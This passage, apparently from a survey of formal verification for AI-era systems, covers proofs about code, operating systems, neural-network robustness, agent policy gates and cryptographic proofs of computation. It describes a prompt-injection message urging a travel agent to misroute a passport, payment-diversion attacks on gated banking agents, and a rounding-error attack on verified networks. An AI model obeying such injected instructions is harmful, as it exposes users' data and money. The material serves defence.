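2. The second read starts at position 40, where 24 bytes remain. Since 40 is less than 64, the library copies 40 bytes anyway, and the last 16 come from memory outside the block.

The harness reads only once, from position 0, where the total and the remainder are the same. It never crashes, so the theorem about it can be proved even though the library has a serious bug. Lim and colleagues don't report a real case of this among the 123 libraries, but programs normally use such functions to read in pieces.

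One proposal is the *verification harness*, which treats its input as a list of library calls to make. Different inputs make the harness call the functions in different orders and with different arguments. Even a correct library may crash if a program reads from a block after closing it, so the harness tracks which blocks are open and skips illegal calls.

Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write such harnesses for 29 libraries, then checked the harnesses by hand. They published them as challenges because the proofs are harder. Each proof has to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and any state the library keeps between calls. The rules about which calls are legal are also a new specification that can be wrong. If a rule is too strict, the theorem would not cover some legitimate uses or any bugs they trigger.

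Another limitation is that the verified programs run on RISC-V processors with musl, a simpler standard library than the widely used glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc. A proof that the RISC-V version makes no memory errors doesn't prove the same of the x86 version, though it is good evidence because both come from the same source code.

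Leip's project, a collaboration between Zellic and V12, aims to close this gap. The function that compares two pieces of text illustrates the difficulty. Its musl version has 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the glibc version that Leip's team had to handle has 316, including 45 jumps. In October 2026 the team published a Lean proof about complete runs of one x86 program that uses glibc. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine and that the operating system never refuses a request for memory. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's main part begins.

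### Proofs that include the hardware

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, included much more of the machine in their proof. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students use, and AI agents wrote the proof. It has about 1.6 million lines, for a kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including the design of the proof method, and the instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

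The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. This must hold however the work of the eight processor cores overlaps, and even if the power fails and the machine restarts. The proof covers several things that seL4's developers assume:

| Item | seL4 | xv6 |
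|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | assumed correct | proved |
| Start-up code | assumed correct | proved |
| Address-translation hardware | assumed to have no effect on seL4's behaviour | in the model; the proof covers how xv6 uses it |
| Devices that write directly to memory | assumed absent or well behaved | the model includes a disk controller |
| Compiler and linker | not trusted on some processors | not trusted, because the proof is about the compiled code |
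| Leaks of secrets between programs | proved for the channels in the model | no theorem |

The theorem limits what xv6 may output but doesn't require any output, so a system that never produced any would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, to show that it responds. They have not proved that every program keeps making progress.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. It also exposed an error in the official formal description of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates it into Lean. Including hardware in a proof therefore replaces a list of assumptions with a detailed model. That model can have its own bugs, but other projects can also use and test it.

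Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise definition, so in practice the language means whatever the CPython program does. Their AI agents translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line and tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November, a second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the work had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash CPython or corrupt its memory. However, the theorems are about the Lean translations, and only tests connect those translations to CPython.

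Computer chips have a similar gap. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026), a formal-methods specialist directed AI agents that produced an application, a compiler and a processor design in five weeks. Lean's kernel checked the first link, from the specification to the circuit descriptions that the Lean code generates. It could not check the later links, because chip-making tools read the language Verilog, and no public program could translate arbitrary Verilog code into Lean.

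Hickey used SAT solvers for those links. The solver searches for an input that makes two versions of a circuit produce different outputs. If none exists, the versions are equivalent. A DRAT certificate could remove the need to trust the solver's answer, but people would still have to trust the program that turned the two circuits into a formula.

The first link also covered only part of the chip. The first design that Hickey submitted for manufacture had 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each. Of these, 288 came from the checked Lean descriptions, and AI agents wrote the parts with the other 614 directly in Verilog.

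### Errors in specifications

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) measured how often specifications are wrong in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a formal specification that a person wrote in Lean. After having three AI systems attempt the tasks and report any problems, the researchers concluded that 80 of the specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers accepted every finding.

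Many of the specifications were too weak. For example, some did not define the program's behaviour for inputs outside the expected range. In 13 other tasks, the English description had more than one reasonable reading.

The AI systems also wrote their own specifications. Claude wrote a valid one for 159 tasks, but this figure is less certain than the count of 80 errors because it relies on Claude's own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues then inspected. CLEVER's stricter test accepts a specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to the human one, and Claude passed it for 67 tasks. In most of the other cases, the human specification was wrong or followed a different reading of the task.

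This shows a limit of comparing two independent formalizations. If they disagree, someone still has to work out which one is wrong. Any two specifications that no program could satisfy are equivalent, so even a proof that the formalizations agree can be worthless.

A correct specification can also be lost when verified software is translated into another language. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to rewrite CompCert's verified core in Lean. In the first version, 1,091 theorem statements were just "True". The project still compiled, since "True" has a trivial proof. Other agents noticed the problem when they compared the Lean version with the original, before most of the proof work had started. The finished version has proofs of all 4,908 statements on the project's list, but only reviews and tests support the claim that those statements match CompCert's.

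### Where the errors were

The bugs in xv6 and the 123 libraries came to light *during* the attempt to prove the programs correct, which is a benefit of verification. The following errors were in other places, and a finished proof might not have revealed them:

| Place | Errors |
|---|---|
| Proof or proof tools | two bugs in the tools behind the verified distributed systems |
| Specification | three in the distributed systems; 80 of 161 in CLEVER; 1,091 statements in the first Lean version of CompCert |
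| System model | CompCert's description of PowerPC; the RISC-V description used for xv6, and its translation into Lean |
| Unverified surroundings | CompCert's front end; 11 bugs in the distributed systems; lean-zip's archive parser and Lean's runtime |

Each study searched differently, and only the CLEVER audit checked every item in a fixed collection, so the numbers can't show which place is the most dangerous. The first row has few errors, but a generator that searches for kernel bugs could add more.

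For AI systems, these results apply most directly to the ordinary software around a model, such as a sandbox or the code that checks permissions. For example, the xv6 theorem guarantees that any program a user runs in a sandbox, even an unverified one, can't damage the operating system's kernel or change any files except those already open when it started. The proof doesn't depend on the program's purpose or author, so the guarantee would also hold for code from an AI model.

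The same theorem does not restrict what the sandboxed program prints to the console, so it does not protect against a program that does harm by misleading the person who reads its output. Ruling out such harm would require a specification of acceptable output, which none of these projects had to write.

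## Experiments with certificates for neural networks

A trained neural network is a long but fixed calculation, so people can make exact claims about its output even though nobody chose its individual steps. Researchers have proved many such claims, mostly about networks far smaller than current language models.

A network consists of *units* arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In a classifier, the last layer gives each label a score, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, and training sets their values.

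### Local robustness

Changing a picture so slightly that nobody would notice can change the label a network gives it. A network is *locally robust* at an input x if no change up to a chosen size ε has this effect:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: label(x′) = label(x)

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) expresses the condition through a margin, the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label. The network is robust at x if the margin stays above 0 for every x′. A *verifier*, a program that tries to prove such claims, therefore looks for a lower bound on the margin.

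There are too many possible x′ to test each one. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each number can change by up to 2 in either direction, one picture has up to 5^3072 altered versions, a number with 2,148 digits.

Robustness doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that called every picture a cat would be robust on every picture. Researchers therefore often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

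### A network with two units

A small example network has one input x and two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Label A always scores 3, and label B scores 2h₁ + 2h₂. At x = 0, B scores 0, so the label is A. The claim is that the label stays A for ε = 1, meaning B scores less than 3 for every x from −1 to 1.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, works out a range for each number in turn:

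1. Both x and −x are between −1 and 1.
2. So h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1.
3. So B's score is between 0 and 4.

This doesn't prove the claim, because 4 is more than 3, but the claim is true. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is −1, so they can't both reach 1 for the same input, which the intervals don't capture.

Splitting into cases restores it:

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so B scores at most 2.
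- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so B again scores at most 2.

The two cases cover every input, so the network is robust at 0 for ε = 1. Intervals without splitting would prove robustness only for ε below 0.75, although the network is robust for any ε below 1.5. It is not robust for ε = 2, because B scores 4 at the counterexample x = 2.

A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by using straight lines as bounds. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. B's score is therefore at most (1 + x) + (1 − x) = 2. The x terms cancel, which can't happen with interval bounds because they don't contain x. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines such straight-line bounds with splitting.

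### Why exact verification is hard

A *complete* verifier eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and memory. An *incomplete* verifier, such as one that uses bounds without splitting, may return "unknown".

Complete verification is possible for ReLU networks because each unit is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving 0. Each case sets every unit to on or off, which leaves only linear arithmetic. The network also has no loops, so verification avoids the undecidability of programs in general. But each unit can double the number of cases. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has 300 units per network, which allows up to 2^300 cases for each.

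Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), are the usual source for the result that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including SAT. The reason is that a network can encode a logical formula. Take the earlier formula with four clauses and no solution. The inputs a and b are between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning "true", and there is one unit for each clause:

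| Clause | Unit |
|---|---|
| a or b | ReLU(1 − a − b) |
| a or not b | ReLU(b − a) |
| not a or b | ReLU(a − b) |
| not a or not b | ReLU(a + b − 1) |

When a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit gives 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The formula has a solution exactly if some such input makes all four units give 0. But a = b = ½ also does this, so the network needs further units to exclude fractions. For example, a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The same construction works for longer clauses and more variables, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether any claim about any network is true could also quickly solve every SAT problem.

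Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 networks built on this principle. Half encode formulas with a solution and half encode formulas without one, so the organisers know the right answers and can test the verifiers for errors.

Although the general problem is NP-hard, people can sometimes verify a particular network quickly, even a large one. If the allowed changes to the input are small enough, most units stay on or stay off for all of them, and the verifier needs to consider both cases only for the remaining units. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people usually resort to incomplete methods for large networks.

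### Certificates from a network verifier

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A result of "robust" means that no counterexample exists, and verifiers have usually produced no evidence for it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that these verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that people have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them.

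Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou, a complete verifier. The certificate is a tree of cases. Each branching point splits one unit into "on" and "off", and each case at the end of a branch comes with a list of multipliers that expose a contradiction. For the network with two units, a counterexample would need 2h₁ + 2h₂ ≥ 3, and the certificate would rule this out as follows:

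| Case | Facts to combine | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, x ≤ 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ 2 |
| x ≤ 0 | h₁ = 0, h₂ = −x, −x ≤ 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover both states of the unit, multiplies each fact by its multiplier and adds the results. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. Some facts, such as h₂ = 0 in the first case, come from the definition of ReLU, not from linear arithmetic. The certificate lists these as lemmas, each with the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

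Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported 113 of the 180 claims as proved. Producing the certificates added 5.7 percent to its running time on average, and checking them took 66.5 percent less time than finding the proofs.

The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million final cases in the certificates. These cases came from 16 claims, and rounding error in Marabou's arithmetic probably caused the rejections. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 cases to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each of them in under 20 seconds. Marabou had therefore reached the right conclusions from faulty evidence, which nobody could have known without the checker.

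These certificates left part of Marabou in the trusted base. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording a proof, so a mistake in that step could go unnoticed. The first checker was also part of Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a separate checker in Imandra, a language that supports exact arithmetic and proofs about programs. Duong and colleagues went further towards the de Bruijn criterion with a certificate format that doesn't depend on any one verifier, and proved their checking algorithm correct. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean to check the bounds and certificates that untrusted outside solvers produce.

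The main difficulty is certificate size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a Marabou certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. As with SAT, no format can keep every certificate short unless NP equals coNP. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary parts of certificates. The best method made certificates 37 to 82 percent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. These reductions help with today's networks, but exponential growth would soon outweigh them. Producing certificates also restricts the verifier, since only some of Marabou's features supported it in the version that *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes.

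### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best overview of what verifiers can do. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice follows a given rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label for ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
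| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same label after small changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Picture generators, each joined to a network that judges the picture | 0.5 to 68 million | the car in the picture is about as far away as requested | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16, a picture classifier | 138 million | same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network without difficulty but failed in more than a third of cases on the small transformers. The number of inputs that can change also matters. The picture generators have only five inputs, and some claims about VGGNet16 allow changes to only one pixel. The transformer benchmark is also harder by design, because its creators removed most claims that a simple method could prove or an attack could refute.

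Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but the network then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for picture classifiers trained in this way, with up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test pictures:

| Pictures and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
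| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The wider CIFAR-10 network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, and the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wider network. The wider network may therefore still be the more robust of the two.

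Unlike the main SAT competition, VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates for claims that no counterexample exists, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Certificates would have been useful on the vision transformer benchmark, where another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 claims and won with 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200, so a program that printed "proved" every time would have received the same score. ACT may well be right, but the organisers counted ten of its results elsewhere as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Seven other verifiers also had such results, including α,β-CROWN, which had one.

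The runner-up, vibecheck, had none. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 claims in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

### A proved network that still fails when it runs

Most verifiers reason about networks as if computers calculated with exact real numbers. Computers actually use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding the 2 gives 16,777,218. For the same reason, two programs can run the same network and get slightly different scores.

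Jia and Rinard exploited this to find pictures that a network mislabels despite a verifier's claim that it is robust. They worked with two small picture classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete verifier:

1. They dimmed a picture until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust there.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the altered picture, within the allowed distance ε, whose margin was closest to 0.
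3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that picture's values, without exceeding ε, until the running network gave a different label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each of two collections, with five common ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest of the three methods for graphics processors, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. They chose each picture to be on the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these figures don't show how often a verified network fails on ordinary pictures.

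A wider margin protects against this attack to some extent. CROWN, an incomplete verifier and a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original pictures in one collection but for none of the dimmed ones. However, when Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they built one that CROWN verified as robust but that still failed under all five methods. Anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source faces this stronger attack.

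Checking certificates in exact arithmetic would catch rounding errors in the verifier, like those in Marabou's 77 rejected cases, but the network would still round when it runs. The exact network is a system model, and the running network differs from it. Jia and Rinard warn that proving the claim for a slightly larger ε than needed gives no guarantee, since a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor.

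A verifier can include rounding in its bounds, but the proof then depends on the order of the program's calculations and may not apply after the program is optimised or run on another chip. Another option is to restrict the network to a coarse grid of values, so that rounding always gives the same result. The verifier's mathematical model then matches what the machine computes, but people have to design and train the network with this restriction.

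VNN-COMP had a related problem because its earlier rules accepted counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the permitted range. One verifier could prove a claim and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the claim's conditions exactly. If the output violates the claim only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the counterexample earns points but can't count against another verifier's proof.

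### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Verifiers treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain how a trained network arrives at its answers, and such an explanation might also make proofs about the network shorter. Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that they trained to pick out the largest of K numbers. Each had a single layer of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each item in the input influences the result. They aimed to prove a lower bound on the model's average accuracy over inputs, which allows for failures on some of them.

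Running the model on every list of numbers gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, and more than 10^18 lists of ten. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a proof could instead compare numbers two at a time, which takes only 4,096 pairs, and work out how much a smaller number could interfere in the worst case. This proof is much shorter, but its lower bound on accuracy may be well below the true accuracy, because the worst cases for different pairs might never occur together.

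*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of the model and returns a worst-case bound. The explanation doesn't have to be trusted, because if the program is correct, a bad explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, but not to a false claim. Gross and colleagues found that understanding the model better allowed shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could measure how faithfully the explanation describes the model. They call this evidence preliminary, and they couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

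Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless errors" as the obstacle to further progress. A trained model follows any simple explanation only approximately, and the remaining differences have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof must therefore assume that these differences all push towards the wrong answer at once. This is the same weakness as in the interval bounds, where both units appeared to reach 1 together, and it gets worse as errors from one part of the model feed into the next. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, which might work for larger models but would no longer give a proof.

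### The distance to frontier models

The most capable language models are transformers, so the results for transformers are more relevant to them than the result for the 138-million-parameter image classifier. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would be about 13,000 times as large as the largest of these networks. Large models also often run in low-precision number formats such as Bfloat16, which Jia and Rinard mention among the changes that can invalidate a proof about rounding.

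More computing power would not be enough, because small changes to a text have no obvious equivalent of ε. Ladner and colleagues describe one attempt to define such changes. A language model turns each variation of a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and each claim covers every point in the smallest box that contains those lists. The network being verified is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that performs a task such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and found counterexamples to the other 662.

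Both kinds of result are hard to interpret. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the same question could fall outside the box that a proof covers. The language model that produces the numbers is much larger than the classifier, and nobody has verified it. The benchmark's designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen messages before they reach a larger model. Current verifiers could handle such filters, but the proof would cover only how the filter classifies the numbers it receives, not how the larger model behaves.

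## Which claims about AI systems can be given a certificate

Verifiers can prove exact claims about small networks, but people usually want to know something broader about an AI system, such as whether an agent will misuse a bank account or a chatbot will help someone make a weapon. Four questions determine whether a checker can help:

1. Is there a precise statement of the claim?
2. Is there a known form of certificate for it?
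3. Can anyone produce the certificate at a reasonable cost?
4. Does the system model match the system in use?

Without a precise statement there is nothing to certify, so the other questions don't arise.

| Claim | Precise statement | Certificate | Producing it | Match with the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code meets its specification | yes, once someone has written the specification | formal proof | practical for many libraries | good for software, weaker for hardware and timing |
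| An agent's actions stay within a written policy | yes, for rules about recorded facts | proof about the whole policy or about each action | practical for simple rules | depends on whether the agent's tools work as described |
| A network's output stays in a set for a set of inputs | yes, for numerical inputs | bounds and a tree of cases | practical for small networks and a few large ones | good, apart from rounding |
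| A company ran a stated computation on particular weights | yes | cryptographic proof | expensive for one answer, far more so for training | good, if people use the output that the proof is about |
| A plan keeps a physical process within limits | yes, for quantities people can measure | invariant or barrier function | practical for simple processes | depends on measurements and maintenance |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | no | none known | – | – |

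Claims about code are the easiest to certify, as the proofs about 123 open-source libraries show, but a formal specification can be as hard to read as the code. Hickey therefore has AI agents restate each specification in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the restatement. Someone who reads only the simpler version may miss part of what the agents proved, but won't think they proved more than they did. Hickey also settles the requirements in prose before any code is written, because a specification written afterwards may only describe what the code happens to do.

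### Keeping an agent within a policy

An AI agent acts by calling *tools*, programs that send emails or make payments, so a gate between the agent and its tools can inspect every action. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial gate of this kind in March. Customers write rules in English, the service translates them into a policy language called Cedar, and a gateway outside the agent's code allows or denies each request. Before a set of rules takes effect, AWS checks it for conflicts, redundant rules and unintended permissions.

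A sequence of calls may do harm even if each call is permitted. *Tether* (2026) describes a way to rule this out with a Lean theorem stating that no list of actions, however long, leads from the starting state to a bad state. In the example policy, a bad state is one in which secret data has reached the text that the agent reads. A language model tries to prove the theorem by induction on the list, or else proposes a sequence of actions that violates it.

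Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, have the agent prove that each call is safe instead, much as a producer does with proof-carrying code. In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The contract has three clauses that must hold at all times:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The family's passport goes only to the consulate.
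- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A program called the Airlock holds the passport and controls the tools. When the agent asks to book a hotel for 900 euros, the Airlock writes the statement the agent must prove, which is that all three clauses will still hold whatever the booking service replies. The agent supplies a Lean proof, and the Airlock makes the booking only if a small checker accepts it. After two nights at 900 euros each, the agent could not prove that the clauses would hold for a third, because the total would be 2,700 euros.

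The agent also receives a message telling it to send the passport to a different address. That address is not on the approved list, so the required statement is false and the Airlock rejects the call, even though it doesn't detect an attack. The guarantee therefore covers malicious agents as well as careless ones.

When an agent books a hotel under a contract, for example, the certificate covers only what the contract records. An AI model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and both parties agree to treat its ratings as correct. If fake reviews mislead that model, the agent can satisfy the contract and still book a terrible hotel.

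Most existing policies are in prose, and translating them into rules is error-prone. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate two customer-service policies, then ran simple mechanical checks on the results. The checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 percent for a retailer. For example, an instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. No user could have been authenticated, so every tool would have stayed blocked.

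With the corrected rules, the share of the agent's booking and order changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. In a separate banking test, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. The gate also blocked some legitimate payments. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8 percent of its tasks with the gate and 79.2 percent without it.

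If the tools respond unpredictably, it may be possible to prove only that harm is unlikely. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs of past tool calls to calculate an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The bound holds for any model behind the gate, so a company can switch models without recalculating it. Because the logs are only a sample, the bound comes with a stated level of confidence. No proof checker can confirm that the tools will keep behaving as they did in the logs.

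### Proving which computation took place

A company could have a careful model tested and then quietly serve customers a cheaper one. A *succinct cryptographic proof* can expose this without revealing the model's weights:

1. The company publishes a *commitment*, a short string calculated from the weights. In practice nobody can find different weights that give the same string.
2. A customer sends an input and receives an output and a proof.
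3. The checker accepts the proof only if it shows that the company has weights that match the commitment and produce this output from this input.

The check can take much less work than the original computation. Most of a network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing A × B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with three million. The checker picks a random column r of 1,000 numbers and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If the calculation uses remainders modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in ten quintillion for a 20-digit prime.

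Succinct proofs use related random tests on numbers that the checker never sees. The random choices usually come from hashing the company's own messages with a fixed formula, so that the company can't pick convenient ones. Unlike with a formal proof, there are proofs of false claims that the checker would accept, and the guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can find one in practice. These systems work with whole numbers, so developers usually have to convert the network's floating-point arithmetic first, and the proof is then about the converted network.

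A proof of training would show that the committed weights came from running a stated program on committed data. Training on one *token*, a word or part of a word, takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing it in normal use, and large models train on trillions of tokens. The computation to be proved is therefore trillions of times as long as producing one token of an answer. The proof would establish which model people are using, and so whether other evidence about that model applies. It would not show that the data were harmless or that the model behaves well.

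Software for cryptographic proofs has had soundness bugs too. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe one in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Their AI auditing tool found it in a scan of more than nine and a half hours, after general-purpose models had found nothing exploitable.

The bug was in a library for *pairings*, calculations that many cryptographic checkers use to decide whether to accept a proof or signature. The library let the prover supply a scaling factor without checking that it belonged to the restricted set of numbers that are harmless here. A dishonest prover could therefore choose a factor that made a false equation appear true. The part of OpenVM that produces the proofs did not have this error, and it could correctly prove that the program had run and answered "yes" even though that answer was wrong. OpenVM has since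 fixed the library.

### A controller for a water tank

Suppose an AI model writes a program to control the water tank of a greenhouse. The tank may overflow if it holds more than 900 litres, and the pump may run dry below 100. Once a minute, the program reads a sensor and either opens or closes the inlet valve. The system model is as follows:

- The sensor reading s is within 10 litres of the true volume v.
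- An open valve lets in 40 to 60 litres a minute, and a closed valve lets in none.
- The greenhouse uses 0 to 30 litres a minute.

The AI's first version opens the valve when the reading is below 120 and closes it when the reading is above 880. In between, it leaves the valve as it is. This isn't safe. If the valve is open, the true volume is 890 and the sensor reads 880, the valve stays open. Another 60 litres can flow in while the greenhouse uses none, which brings the volume to 950. The AI then writes a second version:

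```
if reading < 200:  valve := open
if reading > 800:  valve := closed
```

The certificate for this version is the claim that the volume is between 160 and 870 litres at every reading, together with four short calculations. Here v′ is the volume one minute later:

| Valve during the minute | Facts to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| closed | s ≥ 200, v ≥ s − 10, v′ ≥ v − 30 | v′ ≥ 160 |
| closed | v ≤ 870, v′ ≤ v | v′ ≤ 870 |
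| open | v ≥ 160, v′ ≥ v + 40 − 30 | v′ ≥ 170 |
| open | s ≤ 800, v ≤ s + 10, v′ ≤ v + 60 | v′ ≤ 870 |

The checker first confirms that the program never leaves the valve closed at readings below 200 or open at readings above 800, and then does the additions. If the volume starts between 160 and 870, it will be in that range at every later reading. Between readings, the volume can fall to 130 if the greenhouse takes its 30 litres before any water flows in, but that is still above 100.

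Engineers often express such a range as a *barrier function*, like B(v) = (v − 160)(v − 870). B is zero or negative throughout the range and positive at every unsafe volume. The table shows that if B isn't positive at one reading, it isn't positive at the next. For more complicated systems, where nobody can write a suitable function by hand, people can train a neural network to serve as one. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, Ammann recommends this approach.

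A program that did nothing would fail the specification, because the tank would run dry with the valve closed and overflow with it open. But the proof depends only on when the program may leave the valve open and when it may leave it closed. A neural network could therefore make all the decisions at readings between 200 and 800, as long as a short program took over outside that range.

The certificate leaves these assumptions about the real tank:

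| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate to within 10 litres | If the reading freezes at 500 while the valve is closed, the volume can fall below 100 within 14 minutes |
| The valve works | If it sticks open at 810 litres, the volume can pass 900 during the second minute |
| At least 40 litres a minute flow in when the valve is open | If the supply fails at 160 litres, the volume can fall below 100 during the third minute |
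| The greenhouse uses at most 30 litres a minute | If a new greenhouse raises this to 60, the volume can fall by 20 litres a minute with the valve open |

A monitor can test some of these assumptions while the tank is in use. With the valve open, the volume must rise by at least 30 litres in three minutes, so the reading must rise by at least 10 litres, even if the first reading is 10 litres too high and the second is 10 too low. If it doesn't, something has failed and the monitor can raise an alarm. With the valve closed, a constant reading may only mean that nobody is using water, so detecting a frozen sensor would require a second sensor.

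### Proposals for guaranteed safety

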